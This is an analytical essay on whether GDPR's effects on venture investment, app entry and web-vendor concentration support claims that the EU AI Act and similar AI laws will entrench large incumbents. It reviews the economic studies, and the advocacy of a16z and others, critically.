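# Does GDPR's record show that comprehensive AI regulation will entrench incumbents?

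## What is the argument from GDPR to AI regulation, and who makes it?

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) is the European Union's main privacy law. The EU adopted it in April 2016 and has applied it since 25 May 2018. Opponents of broad artificial intelligence (AI) laws cite it as a precedent. They argue that GDPR burdened small companies with costs that Google and Facebook could easily bear, that founders and investors turned away from Europe, and that a comprehensive AI law such as the EU AI Act of 2024 will have the same effects.

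The argument depends on three claims that need different evidence: that GDPR was costly, that it favoured large firms over small ones, and that AI regulation will repeat the result. Evidence of cost alone does not establish entrenchment, which is a lasting gain in the position of established firms relative to smaller or newer rivals. A law that took two percent of every company's revenue would be expensive, but it would leave the companies in roughly the same position relative to each other.

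### The two laws

GDPR governs what organisations do with personal data, meaning any information about an identifiable person. It also applies to companies outside Europe if they serve or track people inside it. An organisation needs a legal basis before it collects or uses such data. Consent is the best known of the six legal bases, which also include the need to perform a contract and the organisation's "legitimate interests", where the person's rights do not outweigh them. People can ask to see the data a company holds about them and to have it corrected or erased. Companies must keep records of what they do with data, assess risky uses in advance and report serious breaches to a regulator. The maximum fine for the most serious violations is €20 million or 4% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

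The AI Act is closer to a product safety law. It bans a few uses of AI and puts its heaviest duties on the makers of "high-risk" systems, those used in sensitive areas such as hiring or credit. These makers must manage risks, document the system and provide for human oversight. Developers of general-purpose models, the kind behind chatbots, have separate duties, which grow with the model's capabilities. The Act's methods overlap with GDPR's. Bloomberg Government's *Europe’s Landmark Privacy Law Gives Companies a Playbook for AI* (2025) lists risk assessments, data governance and a focus on fundamental rights as the two laws' common core, and describes corporate legal teams reusing their GDPR procedures for the AI Act.

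### How a law can favour large firms

The simplest way regulation can favor incumbents is by imposing a fixed cost. A rule that cost every company €200,000, for example, would take 10% of revenue from a firm with €2 million in revenue but only 0.001% from one with €20 billion. Real compliance costs do grow with company size. Silicon Continent, a newsletter on European economic policy by a former member of the European Parliament, cites surveys that put the cost of GDPR at $1.3 million for small companies and $70 million for larger ones. But larger companies still have an advantage if compliance costs grow more slowly than revenue. If the larger firm in the example paid €10 million, fifty times as much as the smaller one, that would still be only 0.05% of its revenue.

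*Privacy Regulation and Market Structure* (Campbell, Goldfarb and Tucker, 2015) models a different effect, that of consent requirements, and much of the later argument rests on this model. Giving consent takes users time and trouble. A company that offers many services can spread that nuisance over all of them, while a newcomer with one good product has to ask for a fresh agreement before anyone can use it. A rule that burdens every firm can therefore still burden small and new ones most. The effect is worst where the service is free and funded by advertising, because the newcomer can't compensate users by cutting its price. Campbell, Goldfarb and Tucker (2011) had circulated a draft four months before the European Commission proposed GDPR. Project DISCO, a blog run by a trade association whose members include Google and Meta, describes opt-in consent as a switching cost that keeps customers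 with the less effective company they already know.

The model shows what could happen under a consent rule. How well it describes GDPR depends on how often companies need consent, and popular versions of the argument are careless about this. Silicon Continent and Reason Foundation's *GDPR and constraints for AI startups* both write as though GDPR always required consent. The AI Act does not rest on consent, so this part of the theory does not apply to it.

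Third, GDPR can favor incumbents through companies' choice of suppliers. It makes a company answerable for the suppliers that handle personal data on its behalf, and requires it to pick ones that offer sufficient guarantees of compliance. A shop choosing an analytics tool for its website cannot easily check whether a small supplier complies. It may therefore prefer a well-known supplier with a large legal department, even if the small supplier follows the law and has a better tool.

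Investors considering a young data company also have to guess how regulators will read a new law, and the worst-case fine may exceed everything the company owns. In the hypothetical above, the smaller firm's maximum GDPR fine is €20 million, or ten years' revenue, while the larger firm's is €800 million, or about two weeks' revenue. Regulators must keep fines proportionate, so a ruinous fine is unlikely, but a cautious investor may still stay away until somebody has tested the rules.

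Silicon Continent adds that companies with a lot of data from their own users gain when data from elsewhere becomes harder to get. It describes a small Spanish company that cut its database from 300,000 business contacts to 15,000 on the day GDPR began to apply, because it thought it needed explicit consent. If the company had another legal basis for keeping some of those contacts, it deleted more than the law required. That would also be a harm caused by the law, and it would fall mostly on firms without a lawyer to ask.

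None of this guarantees entrenchment. A fixed cost can be too small to matter, and a privacy law can create business for newcomers who sell privacy. Three findings together would show that GDPR entrenched incumbents:

1. Fewer new firms or products entered the affected markets than would have entered without the law.
2. Established firms came to hold a larger share of those markets.
3. The change lasted beyond the period in which companies and investors were adjusting to the law.

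Each of these can be true without the others. The number of new entrants can fall in a market that is shrinking for large firms too. An incumbent can gain market share while losing money if its rivals lose more. A gain in share that disappears after a year is a temporary effect of adjusting to the regulation.

### Andreessen Horowitz and "Little Tech"

Before GDPR took effect, many people predicted that it would help the largest companies. In May 2018, the American libertarian magazine Reason (2018) wrote, "It is not controversial to argue that the GDPR will empower incumbents," citing stories in the New York Times and the Wall Street Journal. The Journal had reported that an EU regulator went to Silicon Valley expecting complaints about the new rules and found the companies relaxed.

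Andreessen Horowitz, the venture capital firm known as a16z, has since become the most persistent advocate of the wider argument about regulation and startups. In April 2018 a16z (2018) described GDPR without alarm, as a practical job that would affect interface design, engineering and contracts at most software startups. But in July 2023 Fortune (2023) reported that Marc Andreessen, one of the firm's founders, had said big companies wanted a "government-protected cartel" in AI, with compliance checklists that only firms with large legal teams could complete. A spokesperson declined to say which companies he meant.

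A year later, Andreessen and Horowitz (2024) turned this argument into a political programme in *The Little Tech Agenda*. They call startups "Little Tech" and say bad government policy is the greatest threat to them. They argue that companies that have succeeded try to "pull the rope ladder up behind them" by lobbying for "a wall of laws and regulations" to keep newcomers out.

The argument is stronger when it doesn't assume that anyone intends to protect incumbents. Guido Appenzeller, an investing partner at a16z, gives that version in the firm's *What Counts as an AI Startup?*. He says a typical AI startup in its portfolio may have seven people, most with doctorates in computer science and none with a background in law. If a law requires an impact report, they must hire someone to write it or pay an outside firm, and they fall behind in the meantime. Meta or Google can put "an army of lawyers"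 on the same task. Lawmakers may sincerely intend to regulate the largest companies but end up burdening the startup, which then has to decide whether to avoid the regulated market altogether. Appenzeller cites Europe as an example of "how not to do it."

Matt Perault, the firm's head of AI policy, worked at Meta for more than eight years. In *Matt Perault on the Little Tech Agenda* (Frazier, Perault and Patja, 2025), he says that Meta's policy team grew from a dozen or two to several hundred people in that time, while some of the startups he now advises have no policy staff and no general counsel. He also helped with a human rights audit at Meta, which he says required staff time as well as a fee, because people inside the company had to arrange the meetings, find the documents and explain the procedures. He considers frameworks similar to the AI Act especially hard on startups, since a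 company must first work out which legal category its product falls into and may then have to complete assessments and audits.

As an account of how a small firm experiences a rule this is persuasive, and nothing in it depends on GDPR. In fact GDPR is largely missing from a16z's written case. *The Little Tech Agenda* does not name it, and refers to Europe only as a "regulation-crazed EU". Perault (2025), in *Setting the Agenda for Global AI Leadership*, warns that a patchwork of American state laws could cripple small developers, without mentioning the European precedent. Appenzeller and Perault (2025), in *To Help AI Startups Compete, Use Revenue-based Thresholds*, assert that steep compliance costs will produce "a more concentrated AI market" and cite no study of any law that had this effect. (Their remedy is to exempt developers below a certain revenue.)

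When the firm's writers cite a precedent, they tend to choose American banking. In 2023, Andreessen cited the Dodd-Frank Act, which Congress passed after the 2008 financial crisis. McCune (2025) also uses it in *The Precautionary Empire*, writing that more than a thousand community banks have closed since the Act while the biggest banks have grown. But the number of American banks had been falling for decades before Dodd-Frank, and McCune does not try to separate the law's effect from that trend. An argument from GDPR that only compared Europe before and after 2018 would have the same weakness.

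Perault invoked GDPR directly in June 2025, in *The Case for Smarter AI Regulation, With Matt Perault* (2025), a podcast of the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a Washington think tank. He had heard a competition law scholar say that many studies found GDPR had reduced venture investment and the number of new startups in Europe, and that there was "literally no study on the other side". Perault named neither the scholar nor the studies. Asking whether any study found that GDPR increased investment is also a lopsided test, because no change or a temporary fall is more likely than an increase. He expected other laws, including the AI Act, to have similar effects on concentration, but added "who knows if this will be right or not", and later wished for more detailed research on GDPR's effects.

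a16z mostly asserts the result, while others who share its view cite studies. ITIF (2025) relies on a working paper by Jian Jia and colleagues, which found a fall in American venture investment in the EU, and Silicon Continent goes through half a dozen studies. a16z also has a financial stake, since it invests in the companies it wants to exempt, which is a reason to check its evidence but not to dismiss it. More recently, Ramaswamy and Perault (2026), in *The Evidence Gap*, complained that judges who must weigh the burdens of state AI laws against their benefits rarely have systematic data on either. They propose that legislatures estimate compliance costs before a law passes and review them afterwards. They do not mention GDPR, although its eight years of data would seem an obvious place to look.

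### Vance in Paris

Vice President JD Vance made the argument at the AI Action Summit in Paris on 11 February 2025, in a speech that Adamson and Madhani (2025) reported as a rebuke to European efforts to curb the risks of AI. Vance said that excessive regulation could kill the industry just as it was taking off, and gave GDPR as an example. According to IAPP's *Deregulation, competition take center stage at AI Action Summit*, he said that smaller companies were abandoning the EU because of the law's "endless legal compliance costs" and the risk of "massive fines". He cited no research. PYMNTS's *Vance* quotes his promise that American law would keep "Big Tech, little tech, and all other developers on a level playing field".

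In the same speech, Vance complained that the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online content, was hurting America's largest technology companies. European rules can burden both large and small companies, but his complaint is a trade grievance, and it is in some tension with the claim that European regulation keeps Big Tech dominant.

The administration has since turned to American states. Ramaswamy and Perault describe an executive order that directs the Commerce Department to identify burdensome state AI laws and creates a Justice Department task force to challenge some of them in court. The case for the order is mainly about conflicts among fifty sets of state rules. GDPR's situation was nearly the reverse, because the EU wrote that single regulation partly to replace a patchwork of national laws.

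### Meta, an incumbent that objects

Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, plainly dislikes laws like GDPR, though one might expect the tech giants to like such laws if GDPR had protected them. In June 2024 it paused a plan to train its AI models on the public posts of European adults after Ireland's Data Protection Commission, its lead privacy regulator in the EU, asked it to wait. Meta called the delay a step backwards for European innovation and began the training about a year later. In September 2024 Mark Zuckerberg joined the heads of Spotify, Ericsson and other companies in an open letter asking for regulatory certainty. The signatories complained that privacy regulators had left companies unsure which data they could use to train models. In July 2025 Meta refused to sign the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, which developers can sign voluntarily to show that they comply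 with the AI Act. Joel Kaplan, Meta's head of global affairs, said that the code created legal uncertainty and went further than the Act itself.

Microsoft, a large incumbent like Meta, is also on this side. It joined the venture capitalists in a statement published as a16z's *AI for Startups*, which favors "market-based approaches" to safety and defends open-source models.

Perault told ITIF that some rules help large companies, while others hurt them but "disadvantage them less than they would disadvantage smaller companies". On this view, Meta's anger is little evidence against the argument, because a company can lose money to a law and still end up further ahead of its rivals. Established companies can also reuse the skills they built for GDPR, whereas a company founded this year has to acquire them all at once. Keith Enright, formerly Google's chief privacy officer, told Bloomberg Government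 that those skills gave companies many of the tools they needed for newer obligations.

The reply works, but only for the relative-burden theory. Andreessen's cartel theory predicts that incumbents will ask for AI regulation, and Meta's conduct in Europe counts against it. The relative-burden theory predicts nothing about what incumbents will say, so it has to be tested with market data. Meta's particular complaint is also mainly about the right to use its enormous stock of European posts, an asset no startup has, rather than about paperwork. A rule that kept Meta from training on those posts would, if anything, narrow its lead.

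### The European version

European critics make the argument from GDPR to AI regulation more strongly than a16z does. EPICENTER's *Europe's TechReg Paradox* (2025), from a network of free-market think tanks, states that GDPR and the AI Act impose burdens "that only large firms can afford" and so reinforce Big Tech's dominance. Academic summaries are more guarded. SIEPR's *Balancing act*, a policy brief from Stanford, concludes that privacy regulation is costly, particularly for smaller firms, and "may benefit" incumbents. Silicon Continent's *Why is the AI Act so hard to kill?* warns that the two laws together will cause Europe as a whole to miss the gains from AI.

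That last fear is different from the fear for small firms. In his 2024 report on European competitiveness, which Silicon Continent quotes at length, Mario Draghi says that limits on storing and processing data put EU companies at a disadvantage against the United States and China. A large German manufacturer and a small Portuguese startup could both suffer from this without either gaining on the other.

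The companies that have protested most visibly are large incumbents. In June 2023 more than 150 executives, from firms such as Siemens, Airbus, Renault and Carrefour, warned in an open letter that the draft AI Act would endanger Europe's competitiveness and technological sovereignty. In July 2025 the heads of more than forty companies, again including Airbus, asked the Commission to suspend the Act's main obligations for two years. These companies fear losing ground to American and Chinese rivals, and their letters are evidence about cost and competitiveness far more than about entrenchment.

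Governments made the same case for their own AI companies. In November 2023, late in the negotiations over the AI Act, France, Germany and Italy circulated a paper opposing binding rules for foundation models, the large general models that other products are built on. They wanted developers to follow codes of conduct and publish descriptions of their models, with no penalties at first, and they wanted the law to regulate applications of AI instead of the technology. This position was almost identical to a16z's slogan of regulating use and not development. France had Mistral and Germany had Aleph Alpha, the two European startups that then looked most likely to challenge OpenAI. The final Act still kept binding duties for general-purpose models.

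Both fears apply to Mistral, which was a small newcomer compared with Google and also the hope of French industrial policy. It lobbied against strict rules for foundation models in 2023 and signed the 2025 request for a pause. Yet in the same month as that request, it agreed to sign the code of practice that Meta turned down. One company's choice doesn't settle the question of costs, but we would not expect Mistral to sign and Meta to refuse if only giants could afford to comply.

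Some critics of GDPR's effects do not conclude that AI laws in general would have the same effects. Avi Goldfarb, one of the three economists behind the 2015 model, told a Canadian parliamentary committee that there was plenty of evidence that GDPR had reduced innovation and helped the largest companies, particularly in advertising technology. He was discussing a Canadian bill that covered both privacy and AI. In the transcript at openparliament.ca, he calls that bill friendlier to innovation than GDPR, especially for small businesses and startups, because its drafters had considered those firms' need to compete.

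## Did GDPR reduce investment in new firms and the supply of new products?

GDPR probably reduced venture investment in young European technology firms for at least its first year, though by less than the most frequently quoted estimates. The evidence on new products is weaker, partly because the law applies so widely that researchers struggle to find an unaffected group for comparison.

Most of the studies use difference-in-differences, which compares the change in a group affected by a law with the change over the same period in a group that isn't. Suppose venture deals in Europe rose from 100 a month to 110 after May 2018, while deals in America rose by 30%, from 200 to 260. If European deals would also have grown by 30% without GDPR, they would have reached 130, so GDPR reduced the number of deals by 20, or about 15%. A "15% reduction" in such a study is measured from the hypothetical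 130, so it can occur even when the actual number of deals rises.

This comparison assumes that investment in Europe and America would have changed in the same way without GDPR. Lasting differences between the continents don't bias the result, because the method compares changes and not levels. But anything else that hit only one continent in the middle of 2018 will look like an effect of GDPR. Researchers can check whether the two moved together before the law, but not whether they would have kept doing so without it. Investment can also shift between the continents. If an American fund turns down a startup in Berlin and backs one in Boston instead, the gap widens by two deals, though Europe lost only one.

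### The venture capital studies

Jia, Jin and Wagman (2018), in *The Short-Run Effects of GDPR on Technology Venture Investment*, applied this method to 21,726 funding rounds from July 2017 to September 2018, taken from Crunchbase, a database of technology companies. They counted weekly deals in each EU country and American state, with health and finance firms in one group and all other technology firms in another. They estimated that once GDPR applied, EU countries had 17.6% fewer deals than the American trend predicted, and 39.6% less money per deal.

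The data after GDPR cover only June to September, which is a short time in which to judge a law. If European investors slow down more in summer than American investors do, part of the decline may be seasonal, and the sample includes only one earlier summer for comparison. The results by firm age also don't fit neatly with the usual account, in which startups suffer most. Deals fell by 19% for firms up to three years old and by almost 30% for firms older than nine, with no clear change for firms in between.

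The final article, *The Short-Run Effects of the General Data Protection Regulation* (2021), published in Marketing Science, is much stronger. It covers January 2014 to April 2019, which is long enough to largely account for the seasonal effects of summer. INFORMS's *GDPR Has Dampened Investment in European Tech Ventures, Study Finds* (2021), a summary from the journal's publisher, reports the main result, a 26.1% fall in monthly deals relative to the United States. The fall was about 31% for ventures that relied more on data and 30.3% for those up to three years old. It was larger in the first six months than in the next six, but some of it persisted.

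Two details make GDPR a more convincing cause. First, comparing the EU with the rest of the world excluding America gave similar results, so an American boom can't be the whole explanation. Second, deals for companies that sell to consumers, and so handle more personal data, had already fallen significantly after the EU adopted the law in 2016, while deals for companies that sell to other businesses fell only once the law applied.

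The study is good evidence that fewer young firms got funding, but it ends less than a year after GDPR took effect, so it can't show whether the shortfall lasted.

### How 17.6% became "more than 50 percent"

Soon after the 2018 paper came out, ITIF, a think tank, wrote that venture capital for EU technology firms had "fallen by more than 50 percent" since GDPR, a loss it put at more than $4 billion a year. ITIF reached the percentage by combining the two estimates. If there are 17.6% fewer deals and each is 39.6% smaller, total investment is 0.824 × 0.604, or about half, of what it would have been.

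Jia and colleagues estimated total funding directly and found a smaller fall than the multiplication gives. Their preferred estimate was a fall of $3.38 million per week for each country and industry group. MediaPost's *GDPR Has Chilling Effect On EU Tech Funding*, quoting another website, compares this with a mean of $23.18 million, which makes it a fall of about 15%.

That estimate caps the largest weekly totals at $175 million so that a few very large rounds don't determine the result. Without the cap, the fall is $13.90 million, or about 37% of the uncapped EU mean of $38.04 million that Jia and colleagues report. A version using logarithms gives a fall of 26.5%. The paper therefore supports a fall in total funding of anywhere from 15% to 37%, but none of its direct estimates reaches 50%.

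The multiplication goes wrong because the 39.6% describes the typical deal, not the mean deal size. The estimate uses the logarithm of deal size, so a given percentage change counts equally in a small round and a large one. If nine startups raise $1 million each and a tenth raises $100 million, halving the nine small rounds shrinks the typical deal by 46% on this measure but reduces total funding by only 4%. Real venture funding is also lopsided. The median EU deal in the sample raised $1.42 million, while the mean was $22.27 million.

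The 39.6% figure is also miscalculated. It comes from a coefficient of −0.396 on the logarithm of deal size, which corresponds to a fall of about 33%, since e^−0.396 is roughly 0.67. The authors converted the coefficient for the number of deals but not the one for their size. With the corrected figure, even ITIF's method gives 45%.

Later accounts overstated the 2021 article's findings in a similar way. ITIF has since written that venture investment fell by 26% relative to the United States, but the 26.1% figure refers to the number of deals. AdExchanger's *Academic Study Shows European Startup Investments Diminished In The Wake Of GDPR* reported a drop of 36%.

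The word "fallen" is also misleading, because venture investment in the EU kept growing until 2021, as Martin and von Grafenstein (2026) point out in their review of the research, *Innovation and the GDPR*. GDPR may have slowed that growth, but European venture capital did not halve.

### American investors pulled back most

A follow-up study, *How Does Privacy Regulation Affect Transatlantic Venture Investment?* (Jia, Jin and colleagues, 2025), compared American and EU investors using data from 2014 to 2019. Monthly EU deals led by American investors fell by 20.63% relative to deals in American ventures, and the money in them fell by 13.15%. For EU investors the corresponding falls were 12.98% and 4.50%, neither statistically significant. EU investors may still have pulled back, since a 13% fall in deals would matter if it were real, but the data are too noisy to distinguish it from zero.

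The explanation is plausible, because an investor in California finds it harder than one in Munich to judge whether a German startup complies with GDPR or how the local regulator will behave. American investors responded partly by joining rounds led by a European investor, and the probability of such joint deals rose by about 37%. NBER's *Privacy Regulation and Transatlantic Venture Investment* (2025), a summary from the organisation that circulated the paper, puts the loss of American investment at about $1.6 billion a year and adds that the pullback eased over time. The pullback therefore looks more like a temporary adjustment than a permanent change, though the data stop at the end of 2019.

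The team has since revised the paper, with a partly different list of authors. Jin, Leccese and colleagues (2025) use a more demanding design, a triple difference. They test whether the gap between industries that depend heavily on data and those that don't changed more in Europe than in America. A shock that hit all European startups equally, such as a weak economy, would cancel out. They find a 19.2% relative decline in funding rounds that had American investors and no European ones.

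The two results, 20.63% and 19.2%, measure different things. The revised figure, 19.2%, excludes rounds in which Americans and Europeans invested together, which the earlier version found had become more common. Some of the 19.2% may therefore be startups that still got American money, but with a European investor alongside. That would still change who evaluates and advises European startups, but they would have lost less capital than one might infer from the figure.

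Jia and Wagman acknowledge support from Data Catalyst for the June 2025 version, and Wagman does for the 2018 paper. Tech Transparency Project's *Working the Refs* (2021), from a watchdog critical of the large platforms, reports that the Data Catalyst Institute's funders included Facebook, Google and the Connected Commerce Council, a small business group that those two companies and Amazon backed. The Data Catalyst Institute lists a January 2020 report of its own titled "Say It Ain't So: GDPR Data Regulation Hurts EU Economic Growth".

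The funding does not make the estimates wrong, and the main article was peer-reviewed. But all of these estimates come from overlapping teams of researchers, so they are one line of evidence, and a replication by economists without that connection would be very useful.

### A lost generation of apps?

*GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps* (Janßen, Kesler and colleagues, 2022) tracked 4.1 million apps in the Google Play Store between July 2016 and October 2019. More than a third of the available apps disappeared when GDPR took effect, and the rate of new entry fell by 47.2%. The study had to compare the market before and after the law because difference-in-differences needs a group the law doesn't affect, and GDPR applies to any app with users in Europe, wherever its developer is.

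"GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps" assumes that a developer launches an app if its expected revenue exceeds the cost of making it. GDPR raises the cost and, by restricting targeted advertising, lowers the revenue. Developers can't tell in advance which apps will succeed, so a fall in entry removes future successes along with failures. If they could tell, they would drop only the weakest apps and users would lose little. The number of new apps that reached 10,000 or 100,000 installations within a year fell nearly as much as entry did. From this, the paper estimates that in the long run users will lose 32% of their consumer surplus, the value they get from apps beyond what they pay.

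Kollnig and Binns, two privacy researchers, answered on a University of Oxford site that Google had removed many of these apps itself. In December 2017 Google announced that apps would have to meet newer technical standards, and it removed those that developers didn't update in time. It had also begun to act against apps that used sensitive data without a privacy policy. The store lost 116,654 apps on 29 March 2018 (the reply misprints the year as 2019), eight weeks before GDPR applied, and about half a million more by the end of April.

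Apple's store had no comparable drop in apps. Its app count held steady between the first and second quarters of 2018, then fell from 2.03 to 1.96 million, continuing a decline that had started in 2016. Europe also accounted for less than 18% of Google Play's revenue, so it is surprising that a European law would eliminate a third of the apps there.

Joel Waldfogel, who co-wrote the paper, addressed some of this in a 2022 podcast interview for the Technology Policy Institute, *Joel Waldfogel on Privacy and Innovation*. He accepted that Google had done some cleaning up of its own. He still considered the fall in entry more important than the mass exit, which he said was unimportant because hardly anyone used those apps. He added that "fragmentary data" showed exit and reduced entry on Apple's platform as well.

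Both sides have good reasons to discount the exit figure, so it should be dropped from the argument. The effect on entry is harder to settle. Kollnig and Binns suggest that stricter review and a new search algorithm on Google Play could also have discouraged new apps, and without a comparison group nobody can separate the effects of those changes from GDPR's. The two explanations may also overlap, because Google and Apple tightened some of their developer rules to prepare for the law.

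A survey of 650 German developers, which Janßen and colleagues conducted in October 2019, suggests a more modest effect. One in seven developers said they had removed an app because of GDPR's new requirements and costs, and one in eleven said they had decided not to launch an app they had already developed. The survey covered only developers who were still in business, so it may understate the damage. The answers show that GDPR stopped some apps, but they fall far short of showing that it stopped half of them.

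### German firms and the 2026 review

Surveys of German companies cover a much wider range of products. Blind, Niebel and Rammer analysed data from ZEW, an economic research institute in Mannheim. According to Martin and von Grafenstein's summary of the study, GDPR had no negative effect on total innovation up to 2020, as measured by sales of new products and by cost savings. It raised sales from incremental innovations, which are new to the firm but not to the market, by 1.8% and reduced sales from radical innovations, which are new to the market, by 0.9%. Smaller and younger firms drove this shift.

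Companies that said GDPR obstructed their innovation also reported higher sales from incremental innovation. Martin and von Grafenstein suspect that firms had to alter existing products to comply, that the survey counted the altered products as innovations, and that customers saw little extra value in them. Another possible explanation is that the law forced companies to tidy up their data and they found improvements along the way.

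The results of surveys by Bitkom, Germany's digital industry association, are far more negative. In 2019, 14% of responding companies said that GDPR had caused innovation projects to fail or kept them from starting. In every year since, at least 56% have said so. The law's effects may have taken time to reach companies, but changes in the survey's wording or sample may also have contributed to the fourfold jump in one year. Companies may also blame GDPR for projects that failed for other reasons.

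Martin and von Grafenstein began their review expecting modest effects at most. They criticize several well-known papers, siding with Kollnig and Binns on the apps and rejecting a study of clinical trials that didn't account for Covid and another on cloud computing. They still conclude that GDPR is having "a significant negative impact on innovation in Europe". The surveys and econometric studies mostly support this conclusion, and the effects are often worse for small and young firms.

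The paper's evidence is much more persuasive about the direction of the effect than about its size. By the paper's own account, the measured effects are mostly small and the data generally end around 2021. One study it cites found that EU firms' total AI patenting fell by 1.1% after 2018. Some of the worst cases also don't involve startups. A Scandinavian medical consortium reported spending more time on GDPR compliance than on research, which is a serious burden but doesn't help incumbents.

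GDPR also created some new business. According to IAPP's *Academic report*, investment in European startups working on privacy and security rose 50% after the law. Martin and von Grafenstein confirm that a compliance software industry emerged, but American firms came to dominate it.

### How much of Europe's gap can GDPR explain?

Anu Bradford, a law professor at Columbia University, argues in *The False Choice Between Digital Regulation and Innovation* (2024) that critics blame regulation for a technology gap between Europe and America that has older causes. She cites a market divided by language and national law, shallow and fragmented capital markets, bankruptcy laws that punish founders who fail, and Europe's attracting less of the world's talent than America does. If she is right, repealing GDPR would do little to help Europe produce a company like Google.

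Venture capital figures support her point about money. Jia and colleagues note that venture investment over the past decade averaged 0.2% of GDP in the EU and 0.7% in the United States. Since 2013, the United States has had 137 venture funds larger than $1 billion, compared with 11 in the EU.

Bradford's causes don't explain why European deals would drop relative to American ones in mid-2018. German bankruptcy law, for example, did not become harsher that May. Her causes do help explain the size of the investment gap, and GDPR accounts for only a small part of it. If GDPR permanently cut EU venture investment by 26%, which is more than the studies show, then without the law Europe would have invested about 0.27% of GDP instead of 0.2%, closing one seventh of the gap with America.

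The share is even smaller by ITIF's own numbers. ITIF puts the cumulative gap between 2015 and 2024 at $1.21 trillion, or $121 billion a year. The annual loss it attributed to GDPR in 2018, using the inflated 50%, was a little over $4 billion, or about 3% of the annual gap.

Bradford's causes could also bias the estimates. A constant difference between America and Europe can produce a sudden divergence if a boom arrives that only one of them is equipped to exploit. Martin and von Grafenstein report that investment in AI more than doubled in America between 2018 and 2020, while in Europe it stagnated or fell. They raise this objection to the cloud study, but it applies to the venture capital estimates too. The triple difference does not rule it out, because an AI boom would favour the same data-dependent industries that GDPR burdens. The 2021 comparison with the rest of the world makes this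 explanation somewhat less likely, since most of those countries also lacked America's capital markets and the EU still fell behind them.

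## Did GDPR strengthen large firms against small ones, and was the law or its weak enforcement to blame?

Google and Facebook gained ground on smaller suppliers of web technology when GDPR took effect, but in most parts of that market the gain had disappeared by the end of 2018. Studies of costs and profits suggest that small firms suffered more than large ones, though the estimates are uncertain. Privacy advocates blame Big Tech's continued dominance on regulators who failed to enforce the law. The limited evidence on this point counts partly against them, because concentration rose again when enforcement became more likely.

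### Which suppliers websites dropped

When someone opens a news website, their browser usually also contacts several other companies, known as web technology vendors. These vendors supply code that sells advertising, counts visitors, plays videos or adds a Facebook button. Many of them receive personal data, so the website may have to answer for them under GDPR.

Johnson, Shriver and Goldberg, in *Privacy & market concentration* (2022; final version in *Management Science*, 2023), recorded these contacts for over 27,000 websites. They drew the sites from the 2,000 most popular in each EU country, the United States, Canada and the world as a whole. Between late May and early December 2018, a program opened each home page up to 14 times, through a connection that made the program look like a visitor in France.

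The average website used 14.5 vendors in the two days before GDPR applied and 12.4 a week later, a fall of about 15%. Three quarters of the fall came within days of the deadline, so it is hard to think of another cause. Advertising vendors lost the most, about 24%, and only vendors of privacy compliance tools gained.

Websites that dropped vendors after GDPR mostly kept the largest ones. When a website had used both Google's advertising platform and a competitor before GDPR and then dropped one, it kept Google 98.9% of the time. In the same choice between Facebook and another social media vendor, websites kept Facebook 87.2% of the time. Both companies still lost customers, but their rivals lost proportionally more. The share of websites using Google Analytics fell from 78.3% to 72.0%, and the share using Facebook fell from 49.8% to 45.0%.

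The theory that consent requirements favour established firms does not explain this result. Concentration rose by about the same amount on websites that used a consent tool as on those that didn't, and very few sites showed visitors a list of vendors. The websites themselves chose which vendors to keep. Johnson and Shriver's slides on the research, *Data minimization & concentration*, sum up the likely motive with the old line "Nobody gets fired for choosing IBM". But the large vendors may also have had better products, which websites would probably have kept whatever their reason for cutting vendors.

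### What the concentration index measures

Johnson and colleagues measured concentration with the Herfindahl-Hirschman index (HHI), the sum of the squared market shares of all firms in a market. Four firms with 25% each give an HHI of 4 × 25², or 2,500, and a monopoly gives 100², or 10,000. American regulators at the time called a market highly concentrated if its HHI was above 2,500. A vendor's market share in this study is its share of all links between websites and vendors, so it reflects the number of customers, not revenue.

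The index for all vendors rose 17.3% in the first week, from 145.7 to 171.0. Without Google and Facebook, it fell from 46.0 to 43.2, so the two companies account for the whole increase.

The 17% increase is only 25 points on a scale that goes up to 10,000. American merger regulators start to worry at a rise of around 100 points. But the base is so low partly because the calculation pools vendors that don't compete. A website can't replace its video host with a chat window. If ten markets of equal size each had a monopolist, each market would score 10,000, but pooling them would give each monopolist a 10% share and lower the score to 1,000.

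The pooled index also counts each of Google's main products as a separate vendor. Together, these products made up 28.8% of all links before GDPR and 31.9% a week later. If the index counted Google as one company, Google's squared share alone would contribute 829 points before and 1,018 after, a rise of 189. The pooled index therefore greatly understates both the market's concentration and its increase in points.

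Johnson and colleagues also calculated the index for separate categories of vendor. The four largest look like this:

| Market | HHI before GDPR | Change after one week | Change by the end of 2018 |
|---|---|---|---|
| All vendors | 146 | +17.3% | +0.6% |
| Advertising | 348 | +25.3% | +6.3% |
| Hosting | 1,892 | +2.3% | −1.5% |
| Audience measurement | 4,116 | +5.8% | −0.2% |
| Social media | 4,251 | +3.8% | −3.6% |

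Audience measurement and social media were already highly concentrated, and each gained well over 100 points in the first week. Advertising has a low score because a website often uses several advertising vendors, which splits the links among many firms. When Johnson and colleagues instead gave each website a single vote to divide among its advertising vendors, the index started at 2,371 and rose by 14.6%.

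### The rebound

By the end of 2018, websites were using as many vendors as before GDPR, and the pooled concentration index was back at its old level. Among the large categories, only advertising was still clearly more concentrated.

People who cite the study against GDPR often leave this out. Others judged the law before the study was finished. Techdirt's *Another Report Shows The GDPR Benefited Google And Facebook* (2019) declared that the EU had handed the two companies the market, and quoted Mark Read, the head of the advertising group WPP, who said that GDPR had "entrenched the interests of the incumbent". Read was talking about advertising technology, and his claim has some support because some of the increase persisted there.

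Johnson and colleagues trust the one-week estimate more than the later ones. They had no unaffected group of websites for comparison, because sites outside Europe also changed their behaviour, and they had only one scan from before the deadline. Vendor use had been growing by about 6% a year, which hardly matters over a week but could hide a lasting effect of the law over six months. Without GDPR, the average website might have had about 15 vendors by December. As vendor use recovered, websites resumed only about a third of the links they had cut in the first week, and most of the growth came from new links to vendors that already existed.

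These are good reasons to believe that GDPR caused the initial jump. But the study's preferred estimate covers a single week, which is too short to show entrenchment. The study also measured market structure, not prices, so it can't show whether Google used its larger share to charge more.

*European Privacy Law and Global Markets for Data* (Peukert, Bechtold and colleagues, 2020) also found, using different data, that Google's market share rose significantly after GDPR, while every other vendor lost share or stayed level. The study followed more than 110,000 websites for 18 months, beginning a year before GDPR applied, so it could account for earlier trends.

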